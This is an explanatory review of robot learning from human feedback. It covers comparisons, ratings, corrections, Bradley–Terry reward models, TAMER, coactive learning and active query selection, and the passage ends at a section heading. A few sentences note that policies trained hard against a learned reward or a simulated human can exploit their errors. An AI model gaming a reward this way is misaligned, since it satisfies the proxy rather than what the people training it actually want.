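# Teaching Robots Through Human Preferences: Results and Weaknesses in Manipulation and Assistance

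## How comparisons and corrections become robot behaviour

In robot learning from human feedback, people shape a robot's behaviour by judging or changing what it does, instead of programming each movement or writing down an objective in advance. A person may pick the better of two attempts at a task, score a single attempt, push a moving arm onto another path, or take over the controls. An algorithm then uses these responses to change the robot's control program. Researchers mainly use this approach for manipulation, such as grasping, folding and assembly, and for robots that physically assist people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two papers from 2011, well before the same idea became a standard way to train chatbots.

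### One task and its vocabulary

When a robot arm hands a cup of water to a person, the *state* is the situation at one moment, including the angles of the joints, the position of the cup, and the position and speed of the person's hand. An *action* is the next command to the motors, such as a small movement or a looser grip. The *policy* is the controller that maps what the robot senses to its next action. A *rollout* is one run of the policy, in simulation or on hardware. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from a rollout, or from part of one. A *reward* is a number attached to each step. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy whose trajectories have the highest expected sum of rewards.

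Someone has to supply those numbers, and for a handover they are hard to write down. A formula would need terms for speed, spilled water and the force on the receiver's hand, as well as weights to balance them. If it penalised only spills, a robot that never let go of the cup would get a perfect score. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, faced this problem when they taught a seven-jointed arm to pass a 1.5-litre water bottle to people approaching at different speeds. They could not say which measurements capture a fluid handover, though people recognise one easily. People also wanted different behaviour at different speeds, preferring a quick, smooth release when the receiver was nearly still but an arm that gave way more easily and a firmer grip when the receiver moved fast.

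Imitation learning avoids the formula by having a person show the robot what to do. The person steers the arm through a number of handovers, and the training program fits the policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning and needs no reward. Its weakness is that a small error can carry the arm into a state that no demonstration contains, where the policy has nothing to copy. This is a case of distribution shift. Collecting demonstrations also takes a lot of work. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (Bıyık, 2025) reports that even large pretrained robot models usually need hundreds of remotely operated demonstrations per task. Many newer systems therefore start from a base policy learned by imitation and refine it with feedback that takes less effort to give.

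### Four kinds of feedback

A *comparison* is a statement that one of two trajectories is better. For example, a person watches two handovers and picks the better one, which requires no skill at operating the arm. The choice doesn't show how much better that handover was, or whether either was good. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and Bıyık warns that such limited feedback can require many more rounds of interaction than demonstrations. Choosing informative pairs reduces the number of rounds. Comparisons also get harder when the options are alike or equally poor. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person wearing a walking exoskeleton who has trouble ranking two uncomfortable gaits.

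A *rating* scores one trajectory by itself. Kupcsik and colleagues accepted both ratings from 1 to 10 and comparisons between handovers, reasoning that a score holds more information but a comparison is easier to give. In practice, people mostly used the scale for handovers that were very good or very bad. This fits Kaufmann and colleagues' general point that people giving scores have nothing to compare against, so they must keep the scale consistent unaided. A person may give a clumsy robot a 6 in the first ten minutes, then give the same performance a 4 an hour later, when the robot has improved and the person expects more.

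With a *correction*, the person changes the motion, for instance by pressing the arm lower as it approaches or by editing a planned path before the robot executes it. This gives the robot information about what to do instead, which a comparison or rating does not. But the person has to spot the error and know how to fix it. Baraka and colleagues add that a correction may leave the rest of the desired behaviour unspecified. If the original motion was recorded, the two versions can also be used as a comparison, with the corrected one marked as preferred.

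An *intervention* is a correction in which the person takes over while the robot is acting, for example by grabbing the joystick to level a tilting cup. (Kaufmann and colleagues reserve the word "correction" for changes made after the attempt and treat interventions as a separate class.) The takeover supplies recovery actions, and its timing suggests that something went wrong shortly before. However, any comparison with the abandoned motion rests on an estimate, because nobody sees how that motion would have ended. Interventions also demand the most attention. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, object that the need for constant vigilance limits the length and scale of training, because supervisors tire, react late and cost money. They are promoting a method without a supervisor, but the objection is hard to dispute. *OHP-RL*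 (2026) adds that a policy which only imitates interventions is limited by their quality and coverage. One response is to convert interventions into preferences, as *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) does on five real-robot tasks.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from a pile of comparisons to a number for every step, most methods fit a *reward model*, a function that scores behaviour. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and estimates scores from pairwise contests. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to short clips of behaviour. Let R_A be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of trajectory A, and R_B the same sum for B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

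$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all recorded answers,

$$L = -\left[\mu \ln P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\ln P(B \succ A)\right]$$

where μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and ½ for a tie.

Suppose the current reward model gives one handover a total of 2 and another a total of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person picks the first handover, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if they pick the second. The unexpected answer also changes the reward model more, because the slope of the loss with respect to the difference is 0.73 in size when the person picks the second handover and 0.27 when they pick the first. Training repeats this over many pairs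 until the totals fit the answers as closely as possible.

Only the difference R_A − R_B appears in the formula. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 73% and the same loss, so comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result and the absolute level is a convention. They shift the learned rewards to a mean of zero before training the policy. A high score therefore does not show that a handover is good, since it may only have been preferred to worse ones. The size of the difference is still meaningful. A difference of 2 predicts that 88% of answers will favour the higher-scoring option, so consistent answers produce wider gaps in the reward model than inconsistent ones. Because the formula uses sums, a single answer also cannot show which step earned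 the reward. The gentle approach and the timely release share the credit until other comparisons separate them.

People also sometimes press the wrong button. Under the plain formula, one such mistake on a pair with a predicted difference of 10 adds 10 to the loss, enough to distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% and caps the loss from one mistaken answer at about 3. Kupcsik and colleagues replaced the logistic noise model with a bell-curve one and added a squared-error term for ratings, so that comparisons and ratings could train the same reward model.

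### Three routes from feedback to a policy

**Planning or reinforcement learning on the learned reward.** The reward model replaces the missing formula. A planner generates candidate trajectories, scores them with the model and has the robot execute the best. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself: the robot acts, the reward model scores each step, and the algorithm makes actions followed by higher total reward more likely. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel: the policy gathered experience and trained on predicted rewards, a program sent pairs of clips to a person, and the reward model kept training on all the answers so far. This approach can use trajectories without labels, because the reward model can score them, and the policy can find behaviour nobody demonstrated. The reward model is an approximation, though, so a policy with this freedom can end up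 exploiting its errors if trained hard against it.

**Imitation weighted by reward.** The training program again fits the policy to recorded or sampled behaviour, but better examples count for more. In the bottle experiment, the weight was proportional to exp((R − V)/η), where R is the estimated reward, V is a baseline for that situation, and η controls how sharply the weights favour good examples. With η at 1, a handover one point above the baseline gets a weight of 2.7, and one a point below gets 0.37. Kupcsik and colleagues collected 40 real handovers before the first update and 10 before each later one. They then drew many artificial examples from the current policy, scored them with the reward model and refitted the policy to the weighted set, limiting how far each update could move it. The method is designed to keep each update near behaviour that the current policy already produces,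 so a good handover that the policy never produces cannot receive any weight.

Some methods update the policy directly from preferred and rejected actions, without a separate reward model. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) describes the main variants. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy to make a preferred behaviour more probable relative to a rejected one. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward with the policy's change in log-probability from the base policy. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation needs only single examples labelled good or bad. Kaufmann and colleagues connect the simplicity of direct methods to text generation, where adding a word leads to a known next state. A robot's action, however, can lead to different states. If a wet cup slips in one of two nearly identical handovers, the person will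 prefer the other, and the update will penalise actions that were just as sound.

### Why physical robots make it harder

Trial and error is slow on physical robots. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) reports that learning to walk often took tens of millions of samples, which can mean months of data collection. For grasping, seven robots gathered data over a few months. A policy trained only on stored data succeeded in 86% of grasps, and another 28,000 grasps raised that to 96%. Better algorithms have since reduced the amount of data needed, and the same review describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk from two hours of its own data. Data is harder to collect for handovers because a person has to take part in every trial. At twenty seconds each, a million handovers would take 231 days without a break.

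Somebody must refill the cup and put it back between attempts. *Leave no Trace* (2017) identifies this reset as the bottleneck for many tasks, since data collection stops while the robot waits. Some tasks can reset each other, as when a robot learns both to pick up an object and to put it down. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) cites a dexterous hand that trained this way for more than 60 hours with no human resets, but argues that such practice still takes up robot time and causes wear. The robot in *The Open Ant* (2026) gradually wore holes in its own feet while learning.

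Exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown, which can injure people nearby. A penalty in the reward teaches the policy to avoid harm only as far as training succeeds. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) argues that penalties cannot replace independent limits on motion, collision detection, emergency stops and human takeover. Many researchers avoid the danger by working in simulation. For tasks in which robot and person physically collaborate, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) found that researchers commonly build a model of the human from recorded data, then train the robot against that model. This saves people time and protects them from injury during training, but the policy adapts to a simulated person in a simulated world and can exploit faults in either.

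### What to ask of a result

Many studies use a *simulated teacher*, a program that answers queries from a known reward. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is probably because human answers arrive late, vary in quality and require a decent interface. The simulated teacher in Christiano and colleagues' work always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Success with such a teacher shows that the algorithm can recover a reward from error-free answers, but not whether people can give those answers or whether their preferences fit a single reward.

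A study can collect feedback from real people without using a real robot. Christiano and colleagues had people judge simulated robots, while Kupcsik and colleagues had a physical robot hand people a bottle. Only the second setup exposes the method to slipping objects, sensor error and the feel of a handover.

A count of labels alone doesn't show how much work it took to collect them. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared clips of one to two seconds and spent three to five seconds on each answer, so 700 comparisons took less than an hour. Forty judgements of a live handover, however, require forty physical handovers. For interventions, the minutes of supervision are more informative than the number of takeovers.

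The number of training trials shows how much training a method needs, and the number of test trials determines how far its success rate can be trusted. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that robot evaluations typically use 10 to 60 trials, which is a small sample. According to *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026), even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 83.2%, and telling a 60% policy from a 70% policy takes about 356 independent trials of each. Finer scoring can reduce the number needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports a gap that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with a continuous score. However, more trials do not ensure that a success rate will hold when conditions change. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues saw a shirt-folding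 policy succeed in 13 of 20 runs, and then in none of 8 from the same starting positions after someone had reorganised the lab.

Three members of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called it a failure and one a success. The team recommends written criteria, an evaluator who neither wrote them nor gave the demonstrations, and a shuffled order so that the evaluator does not know which policy is running. The bottle study falls short of these recommendations. Its headline measure, a rise from about 6.8 to about 8 on the ten-point scale over five repetitions of the training, came from the learned reward model that had guided the policy. Example force recordings from the preferred handovers show lower forces and less jerk, which is limited independent evidence. However, the study covered one object and a small number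 of people, and no outside evaluator scored the handovers blind.

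## Early robots taught by small improvements and ratings, 2009–2016

The earliest of these methods required very little effort from the person, who watched the robot act and pressed one button for good behaviour and another for bad. Each press rated what the robot had just done. Knox and Stone (2009) developed this idea into a framework called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*.

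### Approval and disapproval while the robot acts

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward may result from an action taken long before, so the algorithm has to spread credit over the whole history of actions. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer removes most of this problem, because the trainer considers an action's long-term consequences and presses a button to rate it soon after it happens. The rating can therefore serve as a direct label on recent behaviour, and predicting ratings becomes a supervised learning problem.

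TAMER fits a function Ĥ(s, a), the predicted approval for action a in state s, and always takes the action with the highest prediction. After feedback of value h, it corrects the prediction in proportion to the error h − Ĥ(s, a). It makes no update when the trainer gives no feedback, since the trainer may be satisfied or may have looked away. TAMER needs no separate exploration rule because if the trainer keeps punishing an action, its predicted approval eventually drops below that of another action, which the robot then tries. However, the trainer has to teach the right action in each kind of situation and cannot simply reward the robot for reaching a goal.

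The first tests were in simulation. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, reported that a program trained with human ratings cleared more than 50 lines of Tetris on average by its third game. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, moved to hardware with Nexi, a wheeled robot at MIT. They taught it five navigation behaviours, including approaching an object, stopping at conversational distance from it and turning away. A motion-capture system supplied the distance and angle to the object, and Nexi could turn left or right, move forward or stay still. The trainer rated its behaviour using +1 and −1 buttons on a presentation remote.

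Teaching the robot to approach the object took 27.3 minutes of active training. The four later behaviours took 4.7 to 9.5 minutes each, but by then the trainer had another half day of practice and a better teaching strategy. The trainer was Knox, the first author, so these times are weak evidence of how a newcomer would do.

Most of the failed sessions came from a mismatch between what the trainer saw and what the robot registered. When the object left the cameras' range, Nexi kept acting on its last known position, while the trainer rewarded or punished the robot based on the object's actual position. The team solved this with an audible alarm. Nexi was also slow to start moving after a new command. Because the algorithm credited each press to actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, feedback on a visible movement could go to the wrong action. The team therefore made each action last longer,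 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for the others. Knox, Breazeal and Stone (2012) noted in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* that trainers also sometimes give feedback on an action before it has happened.

Approval is also attractive when a user cannot easily demonstrate a movement. *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) used approval to train a controller for an artificial arm that responds to electrical signals from muscles. The researchers placed four electrodes on the arm of one able-bodied person, who repeatedly reached, relaxed and retracted the arm. The robot arm was simulated and had a moving elbow and wrist. A human trainer saw the target pose drawn over the current one and pressed keys to give rewards of +0.5 or −0.5.

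Unlike TAMER, Pilarski and colleagues' algorithm took future reward into account. An actor chose joint velocities at random around a mean, and a critic predicted future reward. If the outcome was better than predicted, the actor's mean moved towards the velocities just tried. After less than ten minutes of interaction with the trainer, the simulated arm stayed within the target angles most of the time, including on muscle signals recorded on another day. Some poses were consistently off target, which Pilarski and colleagues attributed to the trainer's judgement of what was close enough. They also warned that prolonged inconsistent feedback could make the controller explore more widely and lose a policy that had been working. *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) extended the approach to people who control the robot and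 give feedback at the same time.

### Learning from a slightly better trajectory

In coactive learning, the user shows the robot a better movement, which need not be the best one, whereas a key press leaves the robot to find a better movement itself. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied coactive learning to Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, at a mock grocery checkout. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) added household chores on a second robot, the PR2.

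The robot starts each round with a description x of the task and the objects around it. A planner samples collision-free trajectories, and the robot scores each trajectory y as a weighted sum of features,

$$s(x,y;w)=w\cdot\phi(x,y)$$

where φ(x, y) is a list of measurements of the trajectory and w holds one weight per measurement. The robot proposes the highest-scoring trajectory, y_t, in a simulator, so that nobody has to stand next to a bad first attempt. The user either accepts it or returns an improved version, ȳ_t. The weights then change by the difference in features:

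$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\phi(x_t,\bar y_t)-\phi(x_t,y_t)$$

Suppose a robot carries a cup of water past a laptop and scores paths on only two features, the cup's tilt in tens of degrees and its distance from the laptop in tens of centimetres. Both weights start at zero. The robot proposes a path with features (4, 1), and the user improves it to (3, 3). The difference, (−1, +2), becomes the new weight vector. The old path now scores −2 and the improved one scores 3. A path with features (1, 3), which the user never showed, scores 5.

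One correction can mislead the robot, however. A path at (6, 6) would score 6 and become the next proposal, even though it tips the cup by 60 degrees. If the user picks the path at (1, 3) instead, the weights move by (−5, −3) to (−6, −1). The robot now strongly avoids tilting, but it also slightly favors passing closer to the laptop. The update changes the weight of every feature that differed between the two paths, including those the user didn't care about, and only further corrections can show which ones mattered.

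Users could improve the robot's trajectory in two ways. In re-ranking, they watched simulated trajectories in order of score and clicked on the first one that was better than the robot's top choice. They could also correct a single waypoint. On Baxter they moved the arm by hand, in a mode that cancels its weight, while on the PR2 they dragged a marker on a screen. Both kinds of feedback used the same update rule.

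### What the regret bound guarantees

Regret is the gap, in the user's own hidden scores, between the best possible trajectory and the one the robot proposed. Jain and colleagues adapted an existing proof to bound its average over T rounds:

$$\text{average regret}\le\frac{2C\lVert w^*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t$$

C is a limit on the length of the feature vector, and w* holds the user's true weights. α is the fraction of the gap that the user's improvement closes, and ξ_t is any shortfall from that fraction in round t. A user who closes a tenth of the gap each time has α = 0.1. The condition only has to hold on average over the user's choices, so the user can make occasional mistakes.

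In the proof, each improvement moves the learned weights towards w* by exactly the true score gained. The length of the learned weights after T rounds is at most 2C√T, because each change has limited length and the robot always proposes the trajectory it currently scores highest. The total improvement over T rounds is therefore at most 2C√T‖w*‖. Dividing this bound by α gives a bound on total regret, and dividing again by T gives a bound on average regret.

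If there is no shortfall, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. Smaller improvements slow learning but do not stop it. If users are consistently biased, however, the second term may not shrink. The result also assumes that the user's preferences are a weighted sum of the chosen features. Because the bound applies to an average, it does not rule out a single dangerous proposal, such as swinging a knife past someone's face.

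The proof also requires the robot's proposal to score at least as high as the user's improvement under the current weights. In practice, however, the robot picks the best path from a finite sample. A path the user corrects by hand may lie outside that sample and already score higher, and then this step of the proof fails.

### Grocery checkout and household chores

The offline tests covered 16 checkout tasks and 35 household tasks. Experts rated 1,300 checkout trajectories and 2,100 household ones from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how well each method's ranking agreed with those ratings. The scores below are for the top-ranked trajectory, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback without earlier training. A score of 1 means the method put a best-rated trajectory first.

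| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planner that only avoids collisions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Planner with hand-coded preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learner that treats each correction as optimal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The third method is the most informative comparison because it learned from the same kind of feedback. It treated every slight improvement as a perfect example and accumulated contradictions. As the bound suggests, coactive learning needed more rounds when the feedback was weaker, with users choosing from five random trajectories instead of the top-ranked ones. Training on other tasks gave the robot a head start on a new one, but the advantage disappeared as feedback accumulated.

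The user study was much smaller. Five undergraduates trained Baxter on ten checkout tasks each, stopping when they were satisfied. On average they needed three re-rankings, two hand corrections and 5.5 minutes per task. They favored re-ranking for easy tasks and needed more hand corrections for harder ones. After about five pieces of feedback, users rated the result above that of a system trained on the expert's labels. Two other users trained the PR2 with similar amounts of feedback. Both already knew its software, and the study gives no training times for them.

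The five Baxter users rated their own final trajectories between 3.0 and 4.4 out of 5 on average, and those trained by other users between 3.2 and 4.0. Each user's two averages differed by 0.6 on average, which Jain and colleagues took as a sign that preferences varied slightly from person to person. But two of the five rated other people's trajectories above their own, so the difference is weak evidence that the robot had learned individual tastes. The users had also declared their own trajectories satisfactory just before rating them. The ratings support the modest conclusion that people without robotics training could get acceptable motions from a complicated arm in a few minutes.

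A lot of engineering made those few minutes possible. The researchers designed 75 features to describe the arm's posture, the carried object's movement and its distance from surfaces, including frequency measurements that detect shaking. Other features described pairs of objects by properties such as fragile, sharp, liquid and electronic, so that the robot could learn to keep water away from a laptop. The system received these properties and the complete layout of the scene in advance, and it started after the robot had grasped the object. When Jain and colleagues tested the feature groups separately at the checkout, the features for the object's movement alone scored 0.86, close to the full set's 0.89.

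### Handing a bottle to a moving person

Simulated previews work less well for tasks where feel matters most. A person taking a bottle notices the pull on the hand and the moment of release, and a drawing of the path shows neither. The 2016 study by Kupcsik and colleagues therefore had people judge handovers they had just taken part in. It dealt with the physical exchange, which *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) defines as lasting from the receiver's first contact with the object to the giver's full release.

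The robot estimated the speed of the receiver's hand with a depth camera, then drew seven controller settings from a probability distribution that depended on that speed. Four set the arm's stiffness, two set the distances at which the robot started and stopped following the hand visually, and one set how hard the receiver had to pull before the fingers opened.

To combine the receivers' ratings and comparisons, Kupcsik and colleagues gave every past handover an unknown "latent" reward R̂ and chose the rewards that minimise

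$$J=-\sum_{i}\ln\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat R_{i,1}-\hat R_{i,2}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_p}\right)+\frac{1}{2\sigma_r^2}\sum_j(\tilde R_j-\hat R_j)^2+\hat R^{\top}K^{-1}\hat R$$

In the first term, R̂_{i,1} belongs to the handover the person preferred and R̂_{i,2} to the other one. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, so with σ_p = 1 a lead of one point means a 76% chance of being preferred. The second term pulls each estimate towards the rating R̃ the person gave, which ties the estimates to the ten-point scale. The constants σ_p and σ_r are the noise in comparisons and ratings, and noisier answers count for less. The last term comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns similar rewards to handovers with similar settings and hand speeds, so it can estimate rewards for combinations the robot has never tried. The policy search then used the estimates to shift the distribution towards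 better settings.

Learning lowered the rotational stiffness from a hand-tuned 2.75 to 1.29 newton-metres per radian, so the bottle turned more easily with the receiver's hand. The robot released the bottle once the receiver supported about 80% of its weight, instead of half. For a hand moving at one metre per second, the policy lowered the stiffness in the direction that carries the weight by 281 newtons per metre, which reduced the force on the receiver. When the receiver was nearly still, good handovers took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, while disliked ones typically took one to two seconds because the robot's hand did not let go.

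Typical hand speeds were between 0.1 and 1 metre per second, at most a slow walk, although the paper mentions handovers to marathon runners as a use. The robot also assumed that the hand moved at a constant speed. The study used one object and few participants, and Kupcsik and colleagues acknowledge that the policy does not model how the receiver responds during the exchange or how that response changes over time. It therefore does not account for a receiver who hesitates or learns to pull harder. Four years later, Ortenzi and colleagues still described matching the fluency of handovers between people as an open challenge.

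All of these systems learned quickly partly because researchers had already chosen what the robots could take into account. Nexi's reward model received a distance and an angle, and the handover policy adapted to a single speed. If no feature tracked noise, a checkout user who wanted the arm to move more quietly could have kept correcting it indefinitely without success. The systems were also tested with few people. Knox was an expert in his own method, the prosthesis signals came from someone with two working arms, and seven students trained the coactive robots. These tests showed that the methods could work, but not how often they would fail with the patients and shoppers the researchers had in mind.

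## Choosing which comparisons to ask, 2017–2020

A comparison gives at most one bit of information, so even a perfect answer can at best halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Suppose a robot scores reaching motions on four features, and each feature's weight can take ten values. That makes 10,000 possible rewards, and finding the right one takes at least 14 answers, because 13 can distinguish only 8,192. Choosing pairs at random usually takes more, because the robot could already have predicted many of the answers. Dorsa Sadigh and her collaborators, mostly at Stanford University, therefore developed ways for a robot to calculate which pair to show next.

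### Keeping a distribution over rewards

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) set out the basic method, and *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) built on it. As in coactive learning, the reward for a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(ξ). The robot keeps a probability distribution p(w) over all weight vectors of length at most 1, whereas the coactive robot stored a single set of weights. The limit on length matters little because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged.

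For a pair of trajectories A and B, let I be +1 if the person picks A and −1 if the person picks B. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each answer under the weights w, and Bayes' rule updates the distribution:

$$p(w\mid I)\propto P(I\mid w)\,p(w)$$

The program raises the probability of weights that made the person's answer likely and lowers that of the others. The distribution over weights has no simple formula, so the program represents it with about 1,000 sampled weight vectors and draws a new set after it receives the answers.

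A robot might consider only two hypotheses, each with probability 0.5, that the person wants the arm low or that the person wants it far from an obstacle. The robot shows a low path that passes close to the obstacle, then a high path that keeps its distance. The person chooses the first path with probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. If the person chooses the first path, the hypotheses have weights of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 90% and 10%.

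### Why removing volume can waste a question

Before that division, the weights added up to 0.5 instead of 1. Sadigh and colleagues' criterion treats the missing half as the volume of probability that the answer removed. The robot looks for the pair that removes the most volume, counting whichever answer removes less:

$$\max_{A,B}\;\min\{\mathbb E_w[1-P(+1\mid w)],\;\mathbb E_w[1-P(-1\mid w)]\}$$

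In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found that this criterion can value a useless question as highly as a useful one. Suppose the robot shows the same path twice. The person can only guess, so "first" has probability 0.5 under both hypotheses. Either answer leaves weights of 0.25 and 0.25, which removes half the volume, just as the useful question did. But the probabilities are still 50% and 50%, so the robot has learned nothing.

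No pair can score higher than a pair of identical trajectories. The probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, so the two removed volumes do as well, and the smaller one cannot exceed ½. Volume removal had still worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues argue that this was because the optimiser rarely found the true optimum and stopped at other pairs, which happened to be more informative.

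Near-identical pairs cause a similar problem. If a person's preferred reaching speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, splitting the range in half means asking them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but hardly anyone could tell the two motions apart.

### Measuring what an answer would teach

Bıyık and colleagues replaced removed volume with information gain, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. For an answer q, it equals

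$$I(w;q)=H(q)-\mathbb E_w\left[H(q\mid w)\right]$$

where H is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible answers. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights the person might have. A good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

For the low and high paths, the robot assigns probability ½ to each answer, so the first term is 1 bit. Under either hypothesis, the person gives one answer with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so the second term is 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits. For the two identical paths, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. This is the lowest possible gain, although the same question was a best possible one under volume removal. The calculation takes about as long as the one for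 volume removal.

Questions also become less informative as the robot learns. Once the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the chance of another "first" answer to the same kind of question is 0.82, and the gain drops to 0.21 bits. This suggests a stopping rule. The robot applies a penalty for the time each question takes to answer, and stops when the penalty exceeds the gain from even the best question. With a penalty of 0.3 bits, it would ask the first question and skip the second. Bıyık and colleagues tested this rule only with simulated people.

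The 2019 paper also claimed that choosing the best question at each step comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. The journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), says that information gain carries no such guarantee. A guarantee of this kind requires questions to keep losing value whatever the person answers. In the earlier example, if the second answer is "second", the probabilities return to 50% and 50%, and the same question is worth 0.53 bits again.

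Bıyık and colleagues also tried letting people answer "about equal". In their model, this answer becomes more likely as the two trajectories' rewards get closer, and with their settings its probability reaches 46% for identical trajectories. With this option, a pair of identical trajectories is no longer the optimal question for volume removal. In simulations with 100 random reward functions on each of four tasks, the option helped volume removal considerably, but information gain still learned faster. The simulated people made errors according to the same formula the robot used to interpret their answers, but real people may not.

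### Starting from a demonstration

A demonstration contains more information than a comparison, though people often find it hard to give a good one. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combined the two in a method called DemPref. The person first steers the robot through the task. The robot then assigns each weight vector a starting probability proportional to

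$$\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{\xi\in D} w\cdot\phi(\xi)\Big)$$

where D is the set of demonstrations and β says how far to trust them. Weights under which the demonstrations score well start out more likely. Comparisons then refine this rough estimate, with volume removal choosing the pairs.

In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone on a driving task, 35 on a lunar lander and 20 on a reaching task with a Fetch robot, which has a mobile base and a seven-jointed arm. On the reaching task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which Palan and colleagues attribute to their quality. Several poor demonstrations make the robot confident in the wrong region, and the comparisons then have to correct this.

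Fifteen people trained a physical Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its gripper low. Each person used two methods. DemPref received one demonstration and 15 comparisons, while inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations alone, received five demonstrations. Palan and colleagues chose these numbers so that a simulated person would teach both systems equally well. Any difference in results should therefore come largely from how real people demonstrate and compare.

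Reinforcement learning trained a policy for each learned reward in simulation, and the physical Fetch then performed three runs with the obstacle and goal rearranged. People judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and they preferred it for future use (p = 0.02 for both). The other robot often made no attempt to reach the goal. Its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, so when the obstacle was closer than in training, staying still scored higher than reaching past it.

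The participants judged robots they had trained themselves. They had given their demonstrations through a keyboard, which many found hard, so better controls might have narrowed the gap. Participants did not find DemPref easier to use. Each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate, adding up to more than 11 minutes of waiting in a session of around 30 minutes. One participant also found the comparison questions tricky to understand.

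Palan and colleagues tested one improvement only in simulation. The robot shows the demonstration alongside two new trajectories, and the person ranks all three. The top-ranked trajectory takes the demonstration's place in the next round, so at least one option is always reasonable. This resembles how users of the coactive system improved a path step by step. The method helped most when the original demonstration was poor.

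In the journal version, Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come first. The robot doesn't choose the demonstration, so it adds the same information whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose more informative questions after seeing it. When they simulated both orders, starting with the demonstration was consistently better, though the differences were small.

### Were the new questions easier for people?

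Bıyık and colleagues tested whether information gain produces easier questions. They recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 people for a task with a physical Fetch robot. In each task, a person answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, they also reported significantly fewer information-gain pairs they could not tell apart.

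At the end of the two simulated tasks, people compared the best trajectory under each learned reward and favoured the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The team skipped this step on the Fetch because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long. They also simplified the arm's motion, so that it moved straight to an end position, and dropped average speed from the features. The Fetch results therefore show that people found the questions easier, but not whether the arm behaved better afterwards.

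In the journal version, Bıyık and colleagues cite later research in which the easy questions chosen by information gain could make people think the robot did not understand something it had already learned.

### Asking ten questions at once

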